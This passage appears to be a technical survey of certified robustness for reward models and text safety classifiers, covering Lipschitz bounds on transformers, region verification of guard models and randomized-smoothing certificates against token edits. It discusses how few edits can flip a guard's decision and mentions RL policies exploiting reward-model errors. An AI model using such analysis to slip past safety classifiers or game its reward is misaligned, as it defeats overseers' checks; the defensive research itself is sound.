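Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, reduce the spread of scores without using paraphrases at all. A scalar head computes the score as the product of a weight vector W and the text's final hidden state h:

r = W · h = ‖W‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between the two vectors. Hong and colleagues found that the length of W stays close to 1 during training. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore widens score gaps mainly by pushing hidden states apart, and their lengths become more variable. They argue that this variability makes reward models unreliable on unfamiliar text.

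Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a constant λ times the square of the average score in each training batch. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the overall level of the scores free, and the new term pulls that level towards zero. It also has a less obvious effect. Let the midpoint of a pair be the average of its two scores. Over random batches of B pairs, the expected penalty is approximately

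(average midpoint)² + (variance of the midpoints) / B

The second part discourages the model from scoring both answers to one prompt far higher than both answers to another. It doesn't limit the gap within a pair, because scores of +100 and −100 average 0. Hong and colleagues describe a stronger effect, in which the push on each text's score is proportional to that score. That gradient would come from penalizing the square of each score, which would limit extreme scores more directly than the formula they give.

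On RM-Bench, the strongest penalty raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% on items where style favours the worse answer. It lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 81.9% where style favours the better answer, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. The model evidently relied less on style. The experiment didn't test paraphrases, so the penalty's effect on them is unknown.

A milder penalty helped in reinforcement learning. The policy trained with the regularized reward model wrote answers 39% shorter than one trained with the standard reward model, and its win rate on a benchmark that corrects for length was 9.0%, compared with 8.4%. A separate experiment used another reward model as a stand-in for true human preference. The stand-in's scores stopped improving in the second half of training when the policy was trained with the standard reward model, but kept rising when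 it was trained with the regularized one. Reinforcement learning searches for errors in the reward model, so this evidence is more relevant to worst-case behaviour than a test on random rewrites, though it shows only what one policy found.

### Why a lower average gives no bound

Training on paraphrases can greatly reduce a scorer's average sensitivity, but it doesn't limit ω(x, d), the largest score change that d edits can cause. Suppose the average squared score gap between texts and their paraphrases falls to 0.01. By Markov's inequality, at most 4% of paraphrases from the same source can then move the score by 0.5 or more. This guarantee holds for randomly drawn paraphrases if the average is exact, but someone who chooses the wording can search for the exceptions or use edits that the paraphrasing model would never produce.

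Testing more paraphrases from the same source may not reveal every contradiction. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, one large model gave contradictory scores to 13.8% of recordings when tested with three paraphrases, 21.2% with seven, and still 21.2% with fifteen. The plateau suggests that seven are enough to measure sensitivity to that kind of paraphrase, but other wordings might still produce contradictions in the remaining 78.8% of recordings.

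The training penalty has the same limitation, since it acts only on the texts and paraphrases in the training set. Even if it reached zero there, the score could still change sharply on a neighbouring text. Given Hong and colleagues' observation about W, a bound would have to come from limiting how far an edit can move the final hidden state. If ‖W‖ is about 1, the score changes by at most about as much as that state moves, but none of these methods limits the movement for every possible edit. Constraints on the weights of the earlier layers could, because they apply to all inputs, not just a sample.

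## Bounds computed from the network's weights

Bounds computed from a network's weights are already practical for image classifiers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that are built to have a known Lipschitz constant and can certify a decision in a single pass. The certified distance is the margin divided by the constant (and by √2 if each class has its own output). For text, this distance between embeddings must also be converted into token edits.

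### From embedding distance to token edits

Write the embeddings of a text's tokens as the rows of a matrix, and measure the distance between two such matrices as the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. Suppose someone has proved that the score changes by at most K times this distance. Replacing token a with token b changes only one row, so

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ K · ‖e_a − e_b‖

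where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two tokens. If D is the largest distance between any two embeddings in the vocabulary, k substitutions can change the score by at most K · √k · D.

In an invented example, K = 0.2, D = 1.5 and a request scores 0.9 against a threshold of 0.5. One substitution can lower the score by at most 0.30, which is less than the margin of 0.4, so the decision is certified against any single substitution. For two substitutions the bound is 0.42, which exceeds the margin, so the decision is not certified. If only tokens within a distance of 0.5 may replace each other, as near-synonyms might be, the same bound certifies the decision against up to 15 substitutions. With K = 10, the bound for a single arbitrary substitution is 15, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1.

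The certificate covers a larger embedding distance if it is computed from the network's raw output instead of the score that the logistic function produces from it. The logistic function is steep only near a score of 0.5, but a certificate computed from the score uses the function's maximum slope everywhere. Luo and colleagues show that this slope, the function's Lipschitz constant, is 1/4, not 1 as some earlier work had reported. Suppose the raw output has a Lipschitz constant of K = 2 and the score is 0.98. The score then has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 and a margin of 0.48, which certifies a distance of 0.96. The raw output has a margin of 3.9, which certifies a distance of 1.95.

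Insertions and deletions are harder to bound because they shift every later token, which is also a problem for Hamming distance. Adding a word to the front of a 50-token text whose neighbouring tokens are about 1.5 apart gives a distance of roughly 10.6 instead of 1.5. With K = 0.2, the bound is then 2.1, which is more than the full range of the score. The shift is also a real change to the input, because transformers usually encode each token's position.

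Interval bound propagation, a common alternative to Lipschitz constants, also requires a fixed text length. It encloses the allowed embeddings in a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each entry, and computes, layer by layer, the range of possible outputs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also point out that if any token can replace any other at any position, the box contains every text of that length, which makes verification impossible. Earlier methods therefore mostly restricted replacements to small sets of synonyms.

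### Why attention has no global bound

For a simple network, multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on K. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, which equals the largest singular value of its weight matrix. Common activation functions have a constant of about 1. This method doesn't fit attention, the operation that lets each token in a transformer use information from the others. Attention compares a token's vector with every vector in the text by taking dot products, turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors. The method doesn't account for the input determining both the vectors and the weights that multiply them.

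Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. This holds even when each token's vector is a single number. If three tokens are at 0, s and −s, the token at 0 has a dot product of 0 with all three, so it weights them equally and its output is 0. Moving it slightly towards s gives more weight to the token at s, and the output changes at a rate of (1 + 2s²)/3. That rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no finite constant bounds it for every s.

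Real scorers never receive arbitrarily large inputs. Their vocabulary is finite and their inputs have a maximum length, so some finite constant always exists, but Kim and colleagues stress that it may be too large to help. Most transformers also normalize vectors before attention, which limits their length to some radius R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n tokens within this radius, the constant of one attention head is at most

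√3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² · R⁴ · (4n + 1) + n )

where A is the matrix used to compare tokens and V the one that transforms their average. The bound grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long has a bound about twice as large. When the first term dominates, doubling R quadruples it.

Castin and colleagues also measured how steeply attention layers respond to small changes around real inputs of up to 100 tokens. In BERT, an older language model, the steepness grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, more slowly than the bound. Specially constructed inputs produced square-root growth, but these were vectors fed directly into an attention layer, and there may be no text that produces them. In a trained GPT-2, the steepness could grow faster than the square root of the length, apparently because longer texts had larger vectors after normalization.

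*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a newer local bound, which depends on how attention distributes its weights. To certify a substitution, however, a local bound must cover the whole path from one token's embedding to the other's. Normalization is also difficult to bound because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which greatly magnifies small changes when the entries are nearly equal.

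Researchers have also designed forms of attention that have a global Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a squared distance and use the same weight matrix for queries and keys. This loses little accuracy, but their bound still grows with the length of the text. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) constructs transformers with a built-in bound and proves that they can approximate the functions in a Lipschitz-constrained class, however many tokens the input has. A bounded transformer could therefore represent a suitably smooth scorer, though the theorem doesn't show that training would produce one. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks, which combine nearby inputs with fixed weights.

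### What a small bound costs

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a transformer loses when training enforces a bound. They removed normalization, rescaled attention, and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters that predict the next token of internet text.

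| Limit on each matrix's norm | Proven Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (standard model) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a bound of 10^264 needed four times as much training text as the standard model to match its accuracy. Limiting the bound hurt performance less on smaller tasks. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text, and its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, which may not have been well tuned.

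These bounds are enormous in large part because they multiply worst cases that need not occur together. Suppose one layer multiplies a vector's first coordinate by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100, but the two layers together leave every vector unchanged, so their actual constant is 1. Twelve such pairs in sequence would have a bound of 10^24, and their actual constant would still be 1.

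Residual connections make the problem worse in transformers because they add each block's input to its output. If a block has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and 24 such blocks give a bound of about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues avoid this doubling by taking a weighted average of the input and output, with a weight of 1/N on the output in a network of N layers. This keeps the constant at 1 only if the block's own constant is at most 1. In a 12-layer network with two matrices of norm 16 in each feedforward block, these blocks alone would still give a bound of about 4 × 10^15. The bound for attention also depends on the size of the activations, which the method must bound by assuming the worst case in every earlier layer.

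Across 393,000 tokens, no activation in the model with the bound of 10^264 exceeded 160, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. This is only indirect evidence of smoothness, because a function can have small outputs and still change abruptly. The maximum was also measured only on a sample of ordinary text.

Even the bound of 10 would be awkward to use for counting edits. It measures the distance between two texts by the largest change at any one position, so replacing one token counts as much as replacing every token with an equally distant one. A certificate for a single arbitrary substitution would also have to cover a complete rewrite of the same length. Distinguishing the two requires a distance that adds up changes across positions.

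### Classifiers built around edit distance

Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed LipsLev, a method for building text classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in edit distance. Their classifiers read characters rather than tokens. Each classifier embeds the characters, applies the same convolutional weights to every window of 5 or 10 neighbouring characters, and sums the results over the whole text before choosing a class. An inserted character changes only the windows around it, because later windows shift position but still contribute the same amount to the sum.

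To turn this into a proof, the method compares sequences of vectors by aligning them as cheaply as possible. Matching two vectors costs the distance between them, and skipping one costs its length. For a classifier with one convolutional layer, the margin between two classes changes per character edit by at most

G = ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ · M(K) · M(E)

Here w_y and w_ŷ are the final weights for the two classes, and M(K) is the sum of the norms of the convolution's weight matrices. M(E) is the larger of the greatest length of any character's embedding and the greatest distance between any two characters' embeddings. Training divides each layer by its own constant, which keeps G at or below 1. The certified radius is therefore at least the margin rounded down.

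The next table gives the share of texts that the classifiers label correctly without edits and with one or two character edits. For each dataset, it uses the version with the best certified accuracy at two edits.

| Dataset | No edits | One edit, exhaustive check | One edit, certified | Two edits, attack | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
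| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News (false articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 69.6% | 61.0% | 28.7% | 52.2% | 6.8% |

These texts are short enough, and the alphabet small enough, to check every possible single-character edit, which shows exactly how loose the bound is. On AG-News, 62.1% of texts are robust to all such edits, but LipsLev certifies only 38.8%, so it misses more than a third of the robust texts. The exhaustive check took 29 seconds per text, and the certificate took about 0.01 seconds. On Fake-News, the certificate is almost exact, though that test used only 50 texts.

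The constraint lowers accuracy much more than one might expect from how loose the bound is. In a separate experiment on SST-2, an unconstrained classifier was 86.1% accurate, but its constant was about 450 and none of its decisions could be certified. The constrained version was 65.6% accurate, about ten points better than always giving the same answer, and its certified accuracy was 10.7%.

Longer texts were easier to certify. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest this is because one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. The architecture may also contribute, because a sum over more windows can produce a larger margin without changing the maximum effect of one edit.

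LipsLev is far from certifying current scorers. Its classifiers have a single convolutional layer with 100 filters, whereas the guard models tested for paraphrase flips are transformers with one to nine billion parameters. Extending the method to transformers would require a useful bound for attention and a bound on how much one character can change the tokenization. A radius of two characters covers some typos, but inserting "not" and a space takes four edits.

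### Verifying regions of hidden states

Some recent work avoids bounding the whole transformer by proving guarantees about its last layers only. *WARP* (2026) corrects a language classifier's mistakes by changing an inner layer, then certifies a region around each corrected internal representation. The region's radius is at least the enforced margin divided by twice the product of the last two weight matrices' norms. Because this product includes only two norms, it can stay reasonably small.

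In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to three guard classifiers they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen through each classifier and recorded the final hidden state for each text. They rotated the axes to follow the main directions in which these vectors vary, then drew a box around the vectors from the lowest to the highest value on each axis. The rotation makes the box fit more tightly.

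The check on the box is exact because the last layer is so simple. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and applies the logistic function, which always rises. The lowest raw output in the box is therefore

z_min = Σ min(w_i · l_i, w_i · u_i) + b

where l_i and u_i are the box's limits on axis i. With weights of 2 and −1, b = 0, and a box from 1 to 3 on the first axis and from 0 to 1 on the second, the lowest raw output is 2·1 − 1·1 = 1. This corresponds to a score of 0.73, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags every point in the box. Rotating the box and the weights together leaves all the scores unchanged and adds no error.

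All three classifiers failed this check, even when Kezins and colleagues grouped the vectors into clusters and drew a smaller box around each. They call the points that score below the threshold "safety holes". The single boxes were certain to fail because each contained all 10,000 texts, and the lowest-scoring texts were far below the thresholds, at 0.070 for BERT (threshold 0.48), 0.002 for GPT-2 (0.37) and 0.003 for Llama (0.80). These texts are real misses if their labels are correct, but scoring them would have revealed that without any verification.

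A box could easily fail even without such texts, because its worst corner combines the worst value on every axis. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, and each independently adds between −0.1 and 0.1 to an average raw output of 15. The raw output then has a standard deviation of 3.7, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags almost every text. But the raw output at the worst corner is about −395, so the box would fail, and that failure would be almost no evidence about the texts inside it.

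A box that passed wouldn't cover most new harmful texts either. When Kezins and colleagues built Llama's box from 9,900 texts, it contained only 23 of 100 others. They attribute this to how widely the model spreads its representations of harm, but the number of dimensions explains much of it. A new text has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the box's range in any one dimension. If Llama's 4,096 dimensions were independent, only 44% of new texts would fall inside the box. The same calculation for GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, gives 86%, close to the measured 83%.

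Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the hidden states. They calculated that 90% of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages can differ greatly from the results on real texts. Of 100 harmful texts, the GPT-2 classifier flagged 85%, Llama 100% and BERT 86%. Lowering BERT's threshold to 0.13 raised its calculated percentage to 100% but reduced its accuracy from 90% to 70.5%.

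Most points in any such region correspond to no text, because there are only finitely many texts up to a given length. Kezins and colleagues can't convert a point that fails the check back into a prompt, so a safety hole doesn't show that an attack exists. Shrinking the region can exclude real text. *NLP Verification* (2024) reports that regions chosen to lie safely inside the desired set can be so small that they contain almost no sentence embeddings. If a region passes, points that match no text don't weaken the guarantee, but the guarantee is useful only if the region also contains the texts that matter.

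A verified region covers a token edit only if the edited text's hidden state lies inside it. Checking this for a particular edit requires running the classifier on the edited text, which already gives the score. Covering all possible edits would again require a useful Lipschitz bound for the earlier layers. Randomized smoothing doesn't need this bound because its guarantee comes from the random changes it makes to the input, whatever the network's structure.

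## Certificates from randomly perturbed copies

Randomized smoothing replaces a scorer f with a smoothed scorer g, where g(x) is the average of f over randomly altered copies of the text x. Two texts that differ in a few tokens produce many of the same altered copies, so their averages can't differ much, even if f is erratic. This guarantee applies only to g, so a developer who wants it has to use g in the live system.

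### From copies to a certificate

Chen and colleagues certify a safety classifier f with threshold τ at a harmful text x in five steps:

1. Make a large number of copies of x. In each copy, replace every token with a mask symbol with probability β, independently of the other tokens.
2. Score each copy with f.
3. Average the scores. The average estimates the clean score p_A, which is the exact value of g(x). Computing p_A exactly would mean scoring all 2^n ways of masking a text of n tokens.
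4. Replace the estimate with a lower confidence bound, so that a lucky sample rarely leads to a false guarantee.
5. Calculate the lowest smoothed score that any text within d edits of x could have, given that bound. If this score is at least τ, the certificate holds for d edits.

Step 5 needs no further calls to the model. Chen and colleagues treat it as a packing problem. Each possible copy has one probability of arising from the original text and another of arising from the edited text. The worst possible f gives high scores to copies that are common for the original and rare for the edited text, until their probabilities under the original add up to p_A. Sorting the copies by the ratio of the two probabilities finds this worst case exactly. Because the certificate is calculated for the worst possible f, it holds for any network, including one that a developer can reach only through an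 online interface.

### The masking certificate

For masking, the worst case has a short derivation. Suppose x' differs from x by d substitutions, and apply the same random masks to both texts. With probability β^d, the masks hide all d changed positions. The two copies are then identical, so f gives them the same score. In the remaining cases, at least one changed token is visible, and the two scores could differ by as much as 1. The averages therefore differ by at most 1 − β^d, which gives

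g(x') ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.25 and a clean score of 0.995, the smoothed score is at least 0.245 after one substitution, 0.058 after two and 0.011 after three. After four, the bound is negative, so it gives no guarantee.

Setting d = 1 shows that the smoothed scorer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 − β per substitution. This holds for every f with outputs between 0 and 1, but the gain is modest at low masking rates. Masking a tenth of the tokens lowers the constant only from 1 to 0.9, and reaching 0.1 requires masking nine tenths. For several substitutions, 1 − β^d is a tighter bound than d(1 − β). With β = 0.9 and five substitutions, it is 0.41 instead of 0.5.

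Solving the inequality for d gives the certified radius, which is

log(1 − p_A + τ) / log β

rounded down. With β = 0.1, certifying one substitution takes a clean score above 0.9, two take more than 0.99, and three more than 0.999. Smoothing is much less demanding for images, where the noise is continuous. Chen and colleagues note that a clean score of 0.6 can give an image classifier a large radius at a threshold of 0.5.

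The masking bound is the best that p_A alone can support, even though it looks pessimistic. Consider a detector that flags a text only if one particular word is visible. With β = 0.1, a request that contains the word has a clean score of 0.9, and replacing the word lowers the smoothed score to 0, the lowest value the bound allows. A much better detector could have the same clean score and would then get the same certificate. Chen and colleagues prove that no method that uses only p_A and the range of f can guarantee a higher score. They suggest adding information about f, such as a Lipschitz constant or its smoothed scores on several related texts.

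### Radii for harmful requests

Chen and colleagues certified detectors on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. The detectors were general language models instructed to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and to call unclear requests safe. Such models handle damaged text poorly, so another model, the purifier, first guessed the missing tokens. In the certificate, f is the purifier and the detector together. For each request, they scored a million copies and took a 99% lower confidence bound. The threshold τ was 0.000046.

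Even a perfect detector would have had a small radius in this experiment. If it flags all million copies, the lower bound on p_A is 0.01^(1/1,000,000), or about 0.9999954. With β = 0.1, the formula then gives

log(0.0000046 + 0.000046) / log(0.1) ≈ 4.3

so the radius can't exceed 4. With β = 0.25, the limit is 7. More copies wouldn't raise either limit, because τ alone is large enough to rule out the next integer.

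When smoothing altered tokens anywhere in the request at a rate of 0.1, the average radius with masking was 1.00 for Vicuna-7B, 1.82 for Llama-3-8B, 1.92 for Llama-2-7B and 2.00 for GPT-4o. Replacing tokens with random ones instead of masking them raised GPT-4o's average to 2.02, the highest for any detector in this comparison. These radii are small, but much larger ones would be undesirable because a few substitutions can make such short requests harmless.

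The radii are larger when the attacker can't change part of the request. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues left the first 10 tokens of each request unchanged, added 20 repetitions of a padding string at the end, and smoothed everything after the tenth token. At β = 0.25, Llama-3-8B's average radius was 6.57 with masking and 6.41 with random replacement. This radius counts only substitutions in the smoothed region, so it doesn't cover changes to the first 10 tokens or an added suffix of arbitrary length.

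The next table compares the two experiments for Llama-3-8B with masking. The limit is the radius of a detector that flags every copy.

| Masking rate β | Limit | Average radius, whole request | Average radius, after the first 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.82 | 3.87 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 1.44 | 6.57 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0.94 | 12.35 |

A higher masking rate raises the limit because edited and original texts share more of their copies, but it also lowers the clean score by hiding more of the words that make a request harmful. When masks can fall anywhere, the lower score outweighs the higher limit, and the average radius is only 0.12 at β = 0.9. When the first 10 tokens always stay visible, they often contain enough of the request for the detector to recognize it, so the average radius stays close to the limit. At β = 1, the detector receives only those 10 tokens, so the radius is infinite.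 This guarantee is trivial because the detector ignores any later words, including those that change what the request means.

### What so low a threshold means

With a threshold of 0.000046, the smoothed detector flags a text if about one in 22,000 of its altered copies looks harmful. The certificates are possible because harmful requests easily exceed this threshold, but it is much harder to guarantee that harmless requests stay below it.

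The system can block a harmless question, such as how to kill a Python process. With β = 0.1, masks hide both "Python" and "process" in one in a hundred copies. If the purifier fills the gaps with something violent in 1% of those copies, and the detector flags them, the smoothed score is 0.0001. This is twice the threshold, so the system would block the question even though the detector judged 99.99% of the copies correctly.

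Chen and colleagues chose the threshold with harmless prompts from MTBench, a benchmark of ordinary requests to chat models. They made 100,000 altered copies of each prompt. When the detector flags none of them, the 99% upper confidence bound on the share it would flag is

1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.000046

and they used this value as τ. They point out that this doesn't establish a false alarm rate for harmless text in general. They chose the threshold on the same prompts, and the confidence level applies to each prompt separately. Ordinary prompts are also an easier test than harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as those in XSTest.

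The guarantee disappears quickly as the threshold rises. Chen and colleagues recalculated the certificates of three detectors at β = 0.1 with masking. The average radius was 1.64 at the original threshold, 1.15 at τ = 0.001 and 0.89 at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.1, it was zero with both masking and random replacement. A better detector could not have changed the masking result, because a single substitution lowers the guaranteed score to 0.1 or less. A conventional threshold of 0.5 would therefore also give a radius of zero at this masking rate.

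Lowering the threshold τ further would extend the guarantee, but at β = 0.1 each additional substitution requires a threshold ten times lower. A radius of 5 requires τ below 0.00001. Confirming that a harmless prompt stays below that value would take more than 460,000 copies, none of them flagged.

### Masking compared with random replacement

Random replacement, which Chen and colleagues call the uniform kernel, swaps a token for any other token in the vocabulary with probability β. They prove that, if β is at most 1 − 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, random replacement certifies at least as many substitutions as masking does for the same clean score, threshold and rate. Anyone with a masked copy can turn it into a randomly replaced copy without knowing the original text, by filling the masks with random tokens and occasionally changing a visible one. Averaging f over replaced copies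 is therefore equivalent to averaging some other scorer over masked copies, and since the masking bound holds for every scorer, it also applies to random replacement.

The two methods differ most when the clean score is exactly 1. Random replacement can turn any text into any other text of the same length, so a clean score of 1 means that f gives every such text a score of 1, and no substitution can lower the smoothed score. With masking, a clean score of 1 guarantees only that the smoothed score is at least β^d after d substitutions. But sampling can never show that a clean score is exactly 1, so this difference has no practical use.

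With a large vocabulary, the theoretical advantage of random replacement over masking almost disappears, because a random token is very unlikely to be the one the attacker chose. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods at 12 combinations of clean score and rate, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the radii were equal in 11. The exception was a clean score of 0.93754 at β = 0.25, where masking misses the threshold for a second substitution by about 0.000006.

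In practice, random replacement often did worse than masking because it doesn't show which tokens are noise. Llama-3-8B's average radius over the whole request was 1.54 with random replacement and 1.82 with masking. When GPT-4o replaced the original purifier, a diffusion language model, the average rose to 2.76 with masking but fell to 1.42 with random replacement. GPT-4o tended to change too many words and often turned harmful ones into harmless ones. With smaller language models as purifiers, the average radius was zero, mostly because they didn't follow the instruction to repair the text.

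### Synonym sets

The masking bound is weak because two texts that differ in one token share only a fraction β of their copies. They can share far more if the attacker is limited to certain replacements. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) assumes that an attacker replaces words only with synonyms from a fixed table, which lists words with similar vectors in a standard set of word embeddings.

Their smoothing gives each word a set of up to K related words and replaces the word with a random member of its set. Let q be the smallest share of this set that the word has in common with the set of any of its synonyms. If an attacker replaces R words, the smoothed score changes by at most

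1 − q_1 · q_2 · … · q_R

where the q's belong to the R words with the smallest overlaps. The masking bound has the same form, with β in place of every q. If an attacker replaces 20 words and every q is 0.99, the score can change by at most 0.18. With masking at β = 0.1, the bound for 20 substitutions is indistinguishable from 1.

Many words can have a q of exactly 1 because Ye and colleagues build the sets by following chains of synonyms. If a chain connects fewer than K words, they all have the same set, and exchanging one for another doesn't affect the random copies. A larger K therefore strengthens the guarantee, but it also adds less closely related words to the sets. On IMDB film reviews, a convolutional classifier with K = 20 was correct on 88.5% of reviews and certified correct on 65.6%. With K = 100, these figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, and with K = 1,000 they were 67.5% and 65.1%.

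With BERT as the base classifier, the certified accuracy on IMDB was 87.4%. The certificates hold even if the attacker replaces every word of a review, as long as every replacement is in the table. An unsmoothed BERT was 91% accurate on ordinary reviews, and a known synonym attack reduced this to 20.1%. On a set of Amazon reviews, certified accuracy was 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier method, which was based on interval bounds.

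These results are strong but cover a narrow set of edits. The certificate no longer applies if an edit inserts a word or substitutes even one from outside the table. The table may also pair words that aren't interchangeable in context, since words with similar vectors can differ in meaning.

### Deletion and full edit distance

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) covers insertions and deletions by deleting each token with probability p instead of masking tokens. If someone inserts a token into x, the random deletions remove it with probability p, leaving an ordinary perturbed copy of x. The same reasoning works in reverse if someone removes a token. If someone substitutes a token and both texts undergo the same deletions, the old and new tokens are both deleted with probability p, and the copies then match.

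A single edit of any kind therefore changes the smoothed score by at most 1 − p. Deletion thus gives any scorer with outputs between 0 and 1 a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 − p in full edit distance. For r edits of any kind, Huang and colleagues prove that

g(x') ≥ p_A − (1 − p^r)

which is the masking bound with p in place of β. They derive it by matching the copies of the two texts through their longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order. The exact worst case was intractable, so the true guarantee may be better than the formula indicates.

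Some kinds of edit lower the smoothed score less than the formula allows for. With p = 0.9 and a clean score of 0.98, the smoothed score stays above 0.96 if an attacker removes five words, because the smoothing already removes most words. The guarantee is 0.58 if the attacker inserts five words and 0.57 if the attacker substitutes five.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where a classifier reads a program as a sequence of bytes. As in safety classification, attackers want a harmful input to pass. The tests used an ordinary threshold of 0.5, so a certificate for even one edit requires deleting more than half of each file. The table gives results for the Sleipnir2 dataset, on which the unsmoothed classifier was 98.9% accurate. The last column is the largest radius the formula allows for a classifier with a clean score of 1.

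| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median radius is at or very near the limit in every row, so it depends almost entirely on the deletion rate. The classifier matters mainly because it has to stay accurate on the bytes that remain. Here it stayed accurate even with 99.5% of the bytes deleted, apparently because the signs of malware are spread throughout a file. On a second dataset, VTFeed, deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

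For 91% of the test files, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified against any edits to up to 128 bytes. To show why this radius is useful, Huang and colleagues examined a rule set that security analysts use to detect malware. In 83% of the rule matches on a sample of files, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could avoid most matches with fewer edits than the certificate covers. However, the median certified radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a file.

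Huang and colleagues also set a lower threshold for the "malicious" label than for "benign". This raised the median radius for malicious files to up to 582 bytes without changing the accuracy. The formula requires a threshold of about 0.05 or less for a radius that large. Chen and colleagues rely on the same asymmetry but need a threshold about a thousand times lower because they alter a much smaller share of the text.

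### Deletion certificates for ordinary text

*CERT-ED* applies deletion to text and extends the proof to classifiers with more than two labels. Its certificate compares the share of copies that receive the most common label, μ_1, with the share that receive the runner-up, μ_2. The radius is

log( (2 + μ_2 − μ_1) / 2 ) / log p

rounded down. With p = 0.9, shares of 0.95 and 0.05 give a radius of 5. The next table shows the results for five datasets with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, as the base classifier. The researchers trained it on texts with random deletions. Here each edit affects a whole word.

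| Task (average length in words) | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, news topics (38) | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB, film reviews (231) | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin, spam (228) | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news (270) | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews, satirical news (385) | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

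The method works best when the evidence for a label is spread throughout the text. A spam message is still recognizable from a tenth of its words, so at least half of the test messages reach the maximum radius of 6. A film review's verdict may depend on a few words, and deleting 90% of the review's words lowers accuracy by five points and leaves a median radius of 2. Short harmful requests are harder still, with an average radius of 0.12 at a masking rate of 0.9.

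An earlier masking method, RanMASK, reached the same median radius as deletion on four of the five datasets, and a radius of 7 to deletion's 8 on SatNews. It was slightly more accurate on the short news items and slightly less accurate on the longer texts. Its certificates cover only substitutions, so deletion provides a broader guarantee with little or no loss of accuracy. On IMDB, deletion was also more accurate than LipsLev, at 88.3% compared with about 70%.

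CERT-ED also tests the smoothed classifiers against attacks that are not limited to the certified radius. On AG-News, a synonym attack called TextFooler reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 22.1%, while the smoothed classifier kept 56.1%. Some of this gap may arise because random noise makes it harder to search for a successful attack. The attack saw scores estimated from only 100 copies, and any attack that took more than ten minutes counted as a failure.

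A single deletion rate is a poor compromise when texts vary in length. Deleting 95% of a 400-word article leaves 20 words, but deleting 95% of a 40-word message leaves two. In response, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the rate depend on the length n:

p(n) = max( p_min, 1 − k/n )

The constant k is the average number of tokens that remain in a long text. It is set so that a text of average length has the minimum deletion rate, p_min. If p_min is 0.9 and the average text has 230 words, then k is 23. A text of 460 words loses 95% of its words, and one of 2,300 words loses 99%. The largest possible radius rises from 6 for the average text to roughly 13 for 460 words and 68 for 2,300 words.

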